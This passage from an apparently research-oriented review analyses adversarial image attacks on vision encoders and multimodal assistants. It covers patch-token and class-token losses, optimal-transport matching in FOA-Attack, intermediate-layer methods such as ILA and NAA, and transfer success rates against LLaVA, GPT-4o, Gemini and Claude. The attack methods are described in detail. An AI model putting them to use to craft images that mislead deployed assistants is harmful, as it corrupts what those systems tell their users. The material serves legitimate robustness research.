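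A bigger problem is that, in the second step, most of the change enters through the incoming class token, which an attacker can't alter directly. Before the first block, this token is the same learned vector for every image, so any later change in it has to come from patch tokens. Under the same assumption of equal attention, and with a norm of 1, changing the class token by Δ in the first block requires the patch tokens to change by at least about √N · Δ in total. For 256 patches, that is 16Δ instead of 0.19Δ. Later blocks require smaller changes to the patch tokens because the class token accumulates changes. Mei and colleagues cover those blocks by assuming that the size of the perturbation stays constant through them, but a proof would have to show this.

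The proposition also compares a change in one vector with a change of equal size spread over hundreds. The two attacks actually share a pixel budget, so their effects have to be measured. The measurements support Mei and colleagues. At every budget they tried, the class-token attack changed LLaVA's patch tokens and projected tokens much less than the patch-token attack did.

### Class token against patch tokens in practice

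The most direct test varied only the tokens in the loss, keeping the victim (LLaVA-1.5-7B), the cosine loss and the perturbation budget (4/255) fixed. CIDEr scores a caption by its overlap with human-written captions. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and POPE contains questions about whether particular objects are present.

| Tokens in the loss | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | POPE (F1, %) |
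|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Class and patch tokens | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

The patch-token loss did the most damage on all three tasks, and adding the class token made the attack weaker. Zhang and colleagues had found that adding a pooled term to a token loss helped, even on LLaVA with its own encoder. The results may differ because their pooled term pushed the image away from its caption rather than from its clean class token.

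VEAttack's main results are averages over OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, again at 4/255. The captioning score on COCO fell by 94.5%, from 104.8 to 5.8. Accuracy on TextVQA, which asks questions about text in images, fell by 75.7%, from 33.3% to 8.1%. These are gray-box results, because all three victim models use CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder on which Mei and colleagues computed the images. An untargeted class-token version of AttackVLM caused drops of 79.8% and 66.4% under the same conditions, so using patch tokens increased the drop by about 15 percentage points in captioning and 9 in question answering.

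On VQAv2 the drop was 45.2%, so the 75.7% figure doesn't hold for question answering in general. VT-Attack did better there, with a drop of 59.9%, although it ran for ten times as many steps. Mei and colleagues found that when LLaVA generates answers, it attends less to the image tokens in VQAv2 than in captioning, and more to the words of the question. A model can also guess the likely answer to many general questions without seeing the image.

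The choice of distance mattered as much as the choice of tokens. When the patch-token loss used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, LLaVA's CIDEr score fell only to 39.6, a weaker attack than the class token's 25.5. A squared-distance loss on the class token reached 25.2. The advantage of patch tokens in captioning therefore depends on the cosine loss. Mei and colleagues suggest that a Euclidean loss may concentrate the change in a few dimensions that the projector is insensitive to.

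A test on image classification raises further doubt about the mechanism. Across twelve datasets, CLIP ViT-B/32 classified 58.8% of unaltered images correctly. A squared-distance loss on the class token cut this to 12.3%, and VEAttack cut it to 7.3%, even though a CLIP classifier uses the pooled output, which the class-token loss should affect more directly. The two losses use different distances, so the result has more than one possible explanation, but part of VEAttack's strength may come from a loss that is easier to optimize rather than from the tokens the victim receives.

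On MiniGPT-4, which has a Q-Former, the class-token attack lowered the captioning score from 94.0 to 5.4, and VEAttack lowered it to 10.0. VEAttack did slightly better on three of the four other caption measures. The paper's text and table give different scores, so it is safest to treat the two attacks as tied. VT-Attack's separate losses also performed similarly on MiniGPT-4 and related models, so the choice of tokens seems to matter little for models built on BLIP-2's Q-Former. On mPLUG-Owl2, which has its own further-trained encoder, attacking patch tokens worked much better, with a score of 40.4 compared with 71.6 for the class-token attack.

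### VEAttack on unfamiliar encoders

The transfer results look very different from the gray-box ones. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO for adversarial images computed on three encoders. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for images computed on CLIP and tested on the two CLIP-based victim models, and 16/255 for all others.

| Encoder used for the attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OpenFlamingo | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
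|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 79.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 114.5 | 84.5 | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 119.4 | 86.0 | 128.3 | 19.3 |

Adversarial images work well mainly against models that use the encoder they were computed on. Images computed on CLIP lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only 5 to 6%. The exception was MiniGPT-4, whose score fell from 96.7 to 55.2. Images computed on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL had almost no effect on any other model, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. VT-Attack images computed on those two encoders also failed to transfer, so the problem isn't specific to VEAttack's loss. Adversarially trained encoders were much better surrogates than plain CLIP.

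Mei and colleagues attribute the failure to specialization. They argue that as encoders grow and train on more data, their features become tailored to one language model and one training set, so a perturbation that exploits those features fails on models that lack them. They add that smaller encoders such as CLIP may lack the capacity to respond to the complex patterns that a large encoder produces. In support, they plotted patch tokens from the three encoders with t-SNE, which arranges vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together. The tokens formed three separate clusters.

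The plot is weak evidence because two separately trained networks can represent the same content in different coordinates, and their tokens would form separate clusters even if both networks were vulnerable to the same perturbations. The capacity argument doesn't fit all the results either, because transfer from CLIP to the two larger encoders also nearly failed. Specialization during training remains plausible, and it would also explain why most transfer attacks use several public CLIP models as surrogates rather than the encoder of one finished assistant.

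The table has no row for the class token, so it doesn't show whether patch tokens transfer better. In a smaller test on image-text retrieval, Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack with two methods designed for transfer. VEAttack images computed on CLIP made ALBEF, an older vision-language model, miss the right caption 16.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% and 27.8% for the other two methods. Those methods also apply elaborate transformations to their inputs, which may explain more of the gap than the choice of tokens does.

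### FOA-Attack: which patch should match which

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FOA-Attack, which keeps M-Attack's surrogates, random crops and pooled loss, and adds a patch-token loss. The pairing of patches is computed as part of this loss rather than fixed by position, which would tie a targeted attack to the layout of the target picture. FOA-Attack computes the patch-token loss in four steps.

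**Clustering.** K-means reduces each image's patch tokens to k centers, labeled X₁, …, X_k for the adversarial image and Y₁, …, Y_k for the target. Initially, k is 3. Neighboring patches often carry nearly the same information, which the centers summarize.

The cost matrix has one entry for each pair of centers, C_ab = 1 − X_a · Y_b, which equals the cosine distance when the vectors have length 1.

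**Transport.** Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest total cost. Each adversarial center supplies a share of 1/k, and each target center must receive 1/k. A plan π specifies how much goes from a to b, and the best plan minimizes

Σ C_ab · π_ab

FOA-Attack finds an approximate solution with the Sinkhorn algorithm. It sets π_ab = r_a · exp(−C_ab/λ) · s_b, with λ = 0.1, and adjusts r and s in turn until the plan's rows and columns have the required sums.

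The patch-token loss is the total cost of the plan. FOA-Attack multiplies it by 0.2 and adds it to the pooled loss. Larger weights performed slightly worse in tests by Jia and colleagues.

The paper's statement of the problem makes each row and column sum to 1, but its Sinkhorn updates, which are part of the published algorithm, make them sum to 1/k. Using 1 instead of 1/k makes the loss k times as large, so with three clusters a weight of 0.2 would act like 0.6.

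Consider an example with two clusters on each side. The photograph has a cluster of fence patches and one of sky patches, and the target has a dog and a lawn. The costs are:

| | Dog | Lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sky | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Transport requires the dog and the lawn to each receive half the mass, so the fence and sky clusters can't both move to the dog, even though it is the nearest target for both. Sending fence to dog and sky to lawn gives an average distance of 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.55. Sending fence to lawn and sky to dog gives 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.30, so the second plan is better. The fence is matched to the lawn, although the dog is slightly closer, because the sky is much farther from the lawn than from the dog.

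The Sinkhorn algorithm softens this choice. With λ = 0.1, it assigns a weight of 0.462 to each of the two chosen pairs and 0.038 to each of the others, for a loss of 0.32. The gradient then pulls the fence patches mostly toward the lawn and slightly toward the dog.

Clustering also partly closes the loophole in pooled losses. In the earlier example of an encoder that averages its tokens, k-means with two clusters would put the adversarial tokens (0.5, 0.5, 5) and (0.5, 0.5, −5) in separate groups, so they could no longer cancel. Each center would then have a cosine of about 0.10 with every target token, and the loss would be about 0.90 instead of 0. Tokens within a cluster can still cancel, but k-means groups tokens that are already fairly similar. The loss does weight every cluster equally, whatever its size, so a small dog counts as much as a large lawn.

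FOA-Attack also replaces M-Attack's equal weighting of the three surrogates. It divides each surrogate's current loss by its previous one and gives more weight to surrogates with a higher ratio, meaning those making slower progress. At the default setting, the effect is usually small. If one surrogate's loss falls by 5% in a step while the other two stay the same, the weights become 0.97, 1.02 and 1.02. Random crops can make the losses change by more than 5% in a step, but those changes are mostly noise.

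### How much FOA-Attack gains over M-Attack

Jia and colleagues compared FOA-Attack with M-Attack on 1,000 images at 16/255. They used the M-Attack paper's similarity criterion but with a stricter threshold, 0.5 instead of 0.3. FOA-Attack reached 75.1% on GPT-4o, compared with 60.3% for M-Attack. The corresponding figures were 53.4% and 44.8% on Gemini 2.0, and 11.9% and 6.0% on Claude 3.5.

FOA-Attack's relative lead over M-Attack grows as the success criterion tightens. On GPT-4o, its success rate was 94.8% against M-Attack's 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, and 11.2% against 4.7% at 0.9. Under the strict keyword criterion, also on GPT-4o, FOA-Attack succeeded on 27 of 100 images, about twice M-Attack's rate. One would expect this pattern from a loss that adds local detail to a roughly correct subject.

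These figures overstate the contribution of the patch tokens, however. When an attack with three clusters fails, FOA-Attack tries again with five, and the main results include these second attempts. Tests on 100 images allow a partial separation:

| Version | ASR on GPT-4o | ASR on Claude 3.5 | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% | 90 |
| FOA-Attack, one attempt with 3 clusters | 76% | 12% | 113 |
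| FOA-Attack, failures retried with 5 clusters | 81% | 16% | 217 |
| Same, without the patch-token loss | 76% | 12% | |
| Same, without the pooled loss | 78% | 14% | |
| Same, with equal surrogate weights | 79% | 13% | |

With a single attempt, FOA-Attack gained three points on GPT-4o and two on Claude 3.5, and some of that gain may come from the new surrogate weights. With 100 images, a success rate of 76% has a margin of error of about eight points. Retrying the failed images added another five points on GPT-4o and nearly doubled the running time. M-Attack was not given a retry, but it would probably succeed on some of its failed images too, because its random crops make every run different. Retrying also requires the attacker to know which images failed, and if that information comes from the victim model, the attack is no longer zero-query.

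Removing the patch-token loss lowered the score by five points on GPT-4o and four on Claude 3.5, more than removing either of the other parts. But the version without it scored the same as the full method did after one attempt, and the paper doesn't specify whether that version also had a second attempt. The retry changes the number of clusters from three to five, and this version has no clusters, so it may well have run only once. In that case, the retry could account for the whole difference. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from patch tokens or none.

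In the same experiments, the choice of surrogate had a larger effect. Plain AttackVLM reached 5.3% on GPT-4o with ViT-B/32 as its surrogate, 16.2% with ViT-B/16 and 39.7% with ViT-g/14. At the threshold of 0.3, the ViT-g/14 rate rises to 69.9%, whereas the M-Attack paper reported at most 2% for AttackVLM. The two papers evidently ran the baseline differently, and a gain of a few points from a new loss is small compared with that discrepancy.

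### Unbalanced transport

Balanced transport forces every cluster into a match, even when no good match exists. Suppose that, in the example above, the cost of moving to the lawn is 0.9 from both the fence and the sky, while the costs of moving to the dog are still 0.2 and 0.3. Either the fence or the sky must then move toward the lawn, so half the goods travel at a cost of 0.9. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that these forced matches produce misleading gradients, which exploit accidental similarities in one surrogate and don't carry over to other models.

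The follow-up method, IAU-FOA, lets the plan deviate from the required shares but adds a penalty, which is high for clusters with a confident match and low for those without one. In a simplified example, suppose the penalty is 0.4 per unit left unmatched. Matching the fence to the dog then adds 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.10, and leaving the other half unmatched adds 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.20. The total is 0.30, compared with 0.55 for the best balanced plan, and the sky no longer moves toward the lawn.

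This flexibility could also work against a targeted attack. The photograph and the target usually show unrelated things, so the attack often most needs to create the parts of the target that have no counterpart in the photograph. Balanced transport keeps pulling some patches toward those parts, while a relaxed plan may stop matching patches to them early. Whether the relaxation helps depends on how often a poor match would improve if the attack kept working on it.

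IAU-FOA also changes other parts of the attack. At each step it averages gradients over several copies of the image with altered brightness and color balance, and its surrogates can include encoders trained on images alone. It gives more weight to the surrogates whose similarity to the target is rising fastest, whereas FOA-Attack gives more weight to those making slow progress. Jia and colleagues report that the full method outperforms earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models, but because it changes so many things at once, this result alone doesn't show that unbalanced transport is better than balanced transport.

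## Intermediate-level attacks from image classifiers and how they carry over to CLIP, SigLIP and EVA

From about 2019, researchers developed a series of attacks on the internal features of image classifiers, aiming for adversarial images that transfer to other models. Images optimized with a loss on a middle layer of the surrogate often transferred better than those optimized with a loss on its class scores. It is less clear whether this also holds for the encoders in vision-language models, because the early methods were designed for convolutional networks trained on class labels.

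In the formulas below, f(x) is the output of the surrogate's chosen middle layer for image x. In a vision transformer, this output consists of the patch tokens P(b), sometimes with c(b). As before, the attacker minimizes L.

### The classifier-era losses

Activation Attack pulls the middle-layer features toward those of a picture from another class:

L = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_t)‖

Targeted losses on patch tokens or pooled vectors apply the same idea at a later stage, usually with cosine distance. Untargeted losses push the features away from their clean values, with L = −‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Neural Representation Distortion (NRD), which originally used a single layer of the convolutional network VGG-16.

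The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) instead improves an adversarial image that another attack has produced. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) argues that such an image changes the features in a roughly useful direction, since it transfers far better than random noise. The pixel budget limits the perturbation but doesn't directly limit the resulting change at a middle layer, so a different perturbation within the same budget may change the features much more.

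Let x′ be the existing adversarial image and v = f(x′) − f(x) its effect on the layer. ILA looks for a new perturbation whose effect, w = f(x + δ) − f(x), extends as far as possible in the direction of v:

L = −w · v

Since v is fixed, this maximizes the length of w's projection onto v. Suppose the layer outputs only two numbers and the existing image changes them by v = (2, 1). The table compares three possible effects.

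| Effect on the layer, w | Length of w | Cosine with v | L = −w · v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the existing image | 2.24 | 1.00 | −5 |
| (4, 1) | 4.12 | 0.98 | −9 |
| (1, 5) | 5.10 | 0.61 | −7 |

The loss is lowest for (4, 1), which is nearly twice as long as v and almost parallel to it. A cosine loss would be lowest for the existing image, because no other effect matches its direction better. A loss on length alone would be lowest for (1, 5), which points mostly in a different direction.

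Huang and colleagues also tried a loss with an adjustable balance between magnitude and direction, L = −α‖w‖/‖v‖ − cos(w, v). In the example, it selects (4, 1) for α = 0.5 and (1, 5) for α = 1. With the best α, its adversarial images transferred slightly better than those from the projection loss, but that α differed between models and took considerable tuning to find.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and four convolutional classifiers with about 95% accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. ResNet18 was the surrogate, and ILA was applied to its layer 4. ILA started from an image made with half the original attack's steps, then ran 10 steps of its own.

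| Model tested | Momentum attack | With ILA | Carlini-Wagner attack | With ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 5.7% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| SENet18 | 33.8% | 30.6% | 85.4% | 41.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 35.1% | 30.4% | 84.4% | 41.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% | 90.6% | 57.3% |

ILA lowered accuracy on every victim, by 3 to 7 points more than the momentum attack, which already transferred fairly well, and by 33 to 44 points more than Carlini-Wagner. Carlini-Wagner searches for a very small change that fools the surrogate, so its images probably left plenty of the perturbation budget for ILA to use.

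Huang and colleagues obtained a similar spread on the much larger ImageNet dataset. With images computed on Inception-v3, ILA lowered Inception-v4's accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7% when it started from an attack with random resizing, but only from 21.5% to 16.3% when it started from an attack that already maximized the feature change at all layers. Later work kept the projection and looked for better directions. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020), for instance, compares several choices of guide on CIFAR-100.

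Dispersion Reduction needs neither a target nor an existing attack. It minimizes the standard deviation of the features:

L = σ(f(x + δ))

Changing four activations from 0, 0, 4 and 4 to 2, 2, 2 and 2 lowers their standard deviation from 2 to 0. Flattening a layer this way removes the contrast that later layers use to tell objects from background. Since the loss doesn't involve classes, an attacker can craft an adversarial image using a classifier and use it against an object detector.

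The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) concentrates on the features that support the correct class. It computes the gradient of the class score s with respect to each feature and averages this gradient over many copies of the image with randomly deleted pixels. The averages serve as weights aᵢ in

L = Σ aᵢ · fᵢ(x + δ)

Lowering L weakens features with positive weights, which support the correct class, and strengthens those with negative weights. For example, if two features have weights 0.5 and −0.2, lowering the first by 1 reduces L by 0.5, while raising the second by 2 reduces it by only 0.4. The averaging is meant to remove gradient noise specific to the surrogate.

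The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) estimates feature importance along a path from a black image to the photograph, instead of at one image. It averages the gradient of the class score along this path, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its current value and its value for the black image. The attack reduces positive attributions and makes negative ones more negative, with a factor γ to balance the two. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark of transfer attacks, dates FIA to 2021 and NAA to 2022.

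### Why middle layers helped convolutional classifiers

An attack on class scores only has to push an image across the surrogate's class boundaries. The last layers arrange features around those boundaries, which may be in different places in another network. Middle layers respond to textures and parts of objects, and networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn similar versions of these features. The first layers respond to edges and colors, so they are probably similar across networks too, but a change made there still passes through many later layers that can weaken it.

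If this account is right, the best layer for transfer should come before the best layer for fooling the surrogate. The ILA results fit this prediction. With ResNet18 as the surrogate, layer 4 gave the strongest attack on all three victims, while the best layer for fooling ResNet18 was layer 6 when ILA was combined with the momentum attack and layer 5 when it was combined with Carlini-Wagner. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, layer 6 was best for transfer and layer 9 for fooling the surrogate. As the table above shows, moving the loss to layer 4 made the momentum attack weaker on ResNet18 but stronger on every other model.

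Huang and colleagues found a way to choose the layer without testing any victim model. They ran ILA once for each candidate layer and measured, at every layer, the ratio of the feature change after ILA to the change before it. The ratio usually peaked at the targeted layer, but the peaks disappeared toward the end of the network. Targeting the latest layer that still had a peak gave the best or nearly the best transfer.

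However, these classifiers had all learned the same ten classes from the same images, so their intermediate features were more likely to be similar than those of a CLIP encoder and an encoder that a company trained on its own data.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers gave researchers a new part of the gradient to worry about. In an attention step, each token receives a weighted sum z = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j and aⱼ is the attention it receives. Both change with the image, so a small change in z has two parts:

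dz = Σ aⱼ dvⱼ + Σ vⱼ daⱼ

Pay No Attention (PNA) removes the second sum when it computes the gradient, so the optimizer treats the attention weights as constants and changes only the content that passes between tokens. The idea is that attention patterns are specific to one model, so a perturbation that relies on changing them won't transfer. Zhang and colleagues found that the patches CLIP and LLaVA attend to most overlap no more than expected by chance, which gives this idea some support.

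Token Gradient Regularization sets the most extreme token gradients to zero in each block of the surrogate, so that a few tokens don't dominate the update. Like PNA, it changes the gradient rather than the loss, so an attacker could combine it with a loss at any stage.

Neither idea is certain to help on CLIP. Zhang and colleagues tried three similar techniques on it, and these weakened a pooled attack. The techniques were developed for classifiers, whose class scores usually come from a trained final layer. A loss on image-text similarity may depend more on the gradients that the techniques remove.

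There is better evidence that middle-layer losses work on transformer classifiers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) compares NAA with ILA++, a successor to ILA, on ImageNet. For each surrogate, it reports the best result across all possible middle layers. The table gives the attack success rate on the surrogate and the average rate over 12 other models.

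| Surrogate | ILA++ on surrogate | ILA++ on others | NAA on surrogate | NAA on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 97.2% | 29.8% | 94.6% | 43.5% |
| DeiT-B | 87.5% | 23.7% | 75.3% | 35.4% |
| Swin-B | 84.0% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 21.4% |

NAA was weaker than ILA++ against every surrogate but 8 to 14 points stronger against the other models. Weighting features by importance therefore seems to help transfer from transformers more than enlarging an existing perturbation. The comparison covers only intermediate-level attacks, so it doesn't show whether a middle layer is a better place for the loss than the output. Selecting the best layer afterward also inflates both methods' results, since an attacker without access to the victim models would sometimes choose a worse one.

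### Adapting the losses to a contrastive encoder

NAA's advantage depends on a class score, which is a problem for attacking CLIP. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) point out that many classifier attacks may have limited use on encoders like CLIP's, which have no classification layer to manipulate.

The closest replacement for a classifier's class score is the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings, s(x) = cos(g(x), u). Its gradient with respect to the patch tokens can serve as the weights in FIA or NAA. Grad-ECLIP already computes its patch scores from such gradients, so using those scores as weights in a middle-layer loss would be a small change.

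Without a caption, an attacker could measure similarity to the clean image's own pooled vector. The gradient and every weight would then be zero, as in an untargeted attack that starts from the unmodified image. FIA's random deletions would solve this, because the damaged copies have similarities below 1 and therefore nonzero gradients. This follows from the formulas and has not been measured here.

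Another option is to give the encoder a class layer. Hu and colleagues compared a CLIP-trained ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional encoder, with a version further trained on ImageNet classes. Images computed on the two versions lowered the average overlap score of seven segmentation models from 53.0 to 11.2 and 10.8 points, respectively. Fine-tuning thus seems to leave the encoder about as useful as a surrogate, although this test did not use the class scores. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks (2025)* instead attacks the attention of CLIP and other vision transformers, which requires neither a label nor a caption.

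Depth also means something different in these encoders. A vision transformer keeps the same grid size and number of features from the first block to the last, while a convolutional network such as ResNet18 changes both several times. Both architectures have residual connections, which carry a disturbance in one block directly to later blocks. Neighboring blocks in a vision transformer are therefore likely to give similar results, and Huang and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer may not find a clear peak. Both of these points are inferences from the architecture.

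In many large vision transformers, a few patch tokens, often from plain background areas, are much longer vectors than the rest. Suppose 10 of 576 tokens have length 100, the others have length 10, and an attack changes every token by a tenth of its length. The squared changes total 10 · 10² = 1,000 for the long tokens and 566 · 1² = 566 for the others, so fewer than 2% of the tokens account for 64% of the squared distance. A loss based on distance, projection or standard deviation could therefore drop a lot while most of the image stays intact. Measuring the cosine separately for each token removes this imbalance.

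SigLIP has no class token, so it has no direct equivalent of a loss on c(b). The attacker could replace c(b) with the average of the patch tokens, or use the patch tokens alone. Hu and colleagues' results on CLIP suggest that omitting the class token would weaken the attack only slightly. Their attack was weaker when the loss covered only the class tokens of all 12 blocks, with the same seven segmentation models averaging 38.7, compared with 19.9 when it covered all tokens.

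It is unclear which block to attack in EVA-CLIP, because the encoders differ in depth. CLIP ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, ViT-L/14 has 24, and EVA-CLIP g/14 has 40. A result for block 6 of ViT-B/16 might apply to block 6 of EVA-CLIP, which has the same number of blocks before it, or to block 20, which is at the same relative depth. We have no measurement to decide between them.

The table summarizes what each loss needs and whether Hu and colleagues tested it on CLIP.

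| Loss | What it needs | Change for a contrastive encoder | Test by Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching or pushing away features | A target picture, or only the clean image | None required | Pushing away, on all layers |
| Projection (ILA) | An existing adversarial image | Start from an attack on the pooled output | None |
| Dispersion Reduction | Nothing else | None required | On all layers |
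| Feature importance (FIA, NAA) | A class score | Use similarity to a caption or to the clean image | None |

### Direct tests on CLIP

Hu and colleagues ran Dispersion Reduction and the NRD distance loss on two CLIP encoders, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-L. They compared both with their own loss, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), which minimizes the cosine similarity between each token's clean and altered values, summed over all layers. The attacks were untargeted and used a budget of 8/255, 250 steps and random resizing.

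All of the more than 20 victim models build on CLIP encoders, but many use a different encoder from the surrogate. SAN and FC-CLIP assign each pixel to a category named in words, and their score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent. The score for the three captioning models is CIDEr.

| Victim and its encoder | No attack | Dispersion Reduction, ViT-B/16 | NRD, ViT-B/16 | PRM, ViT-B/16 | PRM, ConvNeXt-L |
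|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-B | 54.1 | 49.1 | 34.3 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| SAN, ViT-L | 57.7 | 50.8 | 44.5 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | 57.0 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 | 106.9 | 105.0 | 101.1 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenFlamingo, ViT-L/14 | 87.3 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| CapDec, ResNet-50x4 | 92.4 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 40.6 | 29.7 |

The two older losses lowered LLaVA's captioning score by only 2% and 5%, while PRM lowered it by 47% using the same surrogate and layers. PRM also cut LLaVA's accuracy on questions that require outside knowledge from 54.1% to 37.6%, while neither older loss took it below 52%. A weak result on CLIP for a loss designed for image classifiers can therefore come from how the loss measures change rather than from the layers it attacks.

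The result for Dispersion Reduction is less reliable than the others. Hu and colleagues describe it as minimizing the standard deviation, but their printed loss has a minus sign, so minimizing it would spread the features out. If their code matches the printed formula, they tested the opposite of Dispersion Reduction. They also applied both older methods to all layers, whereas the originals used one selected layer.

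Further tests on the seven segmentation models separated the effects of two differences between NRD and PRM, which are using cosine instead of distance and comparing individual patches instead of whole layers. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the distance loss left an average score of 42.3. Replacing distance with a single cosine over each whole layer lowered the score to 30.1, and computing the cosine for each patch lowered it further to 19.9. With ConvNeXt-L, the corresponding scores were 32.9, 12.3 and 11.2, so computing the cosine per patch made almost no difference.

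Overlong token vectors would explain this contrast, because they can dominate a cosine computed over a whole layer but not one computed separately for each patch. Large vision transformers are known to produce them, but a convolutional encoder may not. However, Hu and colleagues did not measure the vectors' lengths, and ViT-B/16 is a fairly small transformer. Mei and colleagues also found a cosine loss much stronger than a Euclidean one in their test on LLaVA, so two independent experiments support the advantage of cosine itself.

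The surrogate's training matters especially for the cosine loss. When Hu and colleagues replaced CLIP ViT-B/16 with the same architecture trained on ImageNet classes, the average score rose from 19.9 to 36.8 under PRM, but only from 42.3 to 44.4 under NRD. They suggest that directions carry more of the meaning in CLIP's features because its training loss compares directions and ignores lengths. The two encoders also learned from very different images, which could explain part of the gap.

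### Which layer of CLIP to attack

The table gives a limited comparison of depths on the same seven models. All results use PRM, and each score is an average over the models. Lower scores again mean a stronger attack.

| Part of the surrogate in the loss | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| All layers | 19.9 | 11.2 |
| One middle layer | 26.1 | 37.4 |
| Last layer | 31.8 | 21.7 |

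Attacking all layers worked best on both encoders and for all seven victims. One possible reason, according to Hu and colleagues, is that some victims take features from particular layers, and an attacker doesn't know which. Another is that different layers may act like a small ensemble of surrogates, so a perturbation that disturbs all of them depends less on the peculiarities of any one. SGHA-Attack builds on a similar idea with targeted losses at several blocks.

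For ViT-B/16, attacking the middle layer (block 6 of 12) worked better than attacking the last layer on all seven victim models. This looks like the pattern from convolutional classifiers. A plausible cause is that CLIP's training never uses the patch tokens that the last block outputs.

But the last-layer figures for ViT-B/16 may be wrong. For six of the seven victims, they match, to two decimal places, the figures from another of the paper's tests, in which PRM attacked all layers without random resizing. Two different attacks are unlikely to match so closely, so one set is probably a copying error. If the error is in the layer comparison, the paper has no valid last-layer result for ViT-B/16, and the middle layer's advantage over the last is unproven. The comparison between all layers and block 6 isn't affected.

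ConvNeXt-L shows the opposite order, with attacks on the last layer transferring much better than attacks on the middle one. But the "middle" layer in this test is in the first of the encoder's three attacked stages, so it is really an early layer. The result agrees with the earlier finding on image classifiers that attacks on very early layers transfer poorly, but it doesn't show how well an attack on a true middle layer would transfer.

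Two single-layer results per encoder are too few to show how the attack's performance varies across layers. Blocks 3 or 9 of ViT-B/16 might do better than block 6, though the strong residual connections may keep differences between neighboring blocks small. The ranking of layers may also differ for a chat model that uses only the second-to-last block, because segmentation models use features for every patch and sometimes from several depths.

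### Transfer between encoders

Inkawhich and colleagues attack the encoder's final image feature instead of a middle layer, so their results serve as a comparison for intermediate-level attacks. Their attack minimizes the cosine similarity between the clean and altered versions of that feature. They computed adversarial images on one CLIP model with a perturbation limit of 16/255, 20 steps, momentum and random resizing, then measured the accuracy of the other models in a pool of eight. Three of the eight came from OpenAI and five from LAION, an organization that publishes large collections of captioned images and models trained on them.

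| Surrogate | Accuracy on pet breeds | Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 31.6% | 40.6% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 19.4% | 30.2% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 together | 7.9% | 15.3% |
| The same two with DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 4.0% | 10.4% |

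OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the size of encoder that LLaVA uses, was the worst surrogate in the pool. On pet breeds, attacks from LAION's encoder of the same size left the victim models with about a third of the accuracy they kept under attacks from OpenAI's. The mix of models in the pool explains some of this gap, since a LAION surrogate was tested against four other LAION models and three OpenAI models, while an OpenAI surrogate was tested against five LAION models and two other OpenAI models. Even so, a layer curve measured on one CLIP encoder may not hold for another with the same architecture but different training data.

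The attacks transferred unevenly to encoders outside the CLIP family. Adversarial images made with the two LAION CLIP models reduced accuracy on pet breeds to 11.0% for SWAG, which was trained on weak labels, but only to 38.1% for DINOv2. Images made with a smaller SWAG model left DINOv2 at 70.3%. Adding a smaller DINOv2 model to the two CLIP models reduced accuracy to 2.5% for DINOv2 and 4.9% for SWAG.

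Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report much lower rates in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. They tested two CLIP encoders as well as ALBEF and TCL, older models that process image and text jointly. The table gives their results for plain PGD on the image at 8/255. An attack succeeds if a model that ranked a correct caption first no longer does so.

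| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
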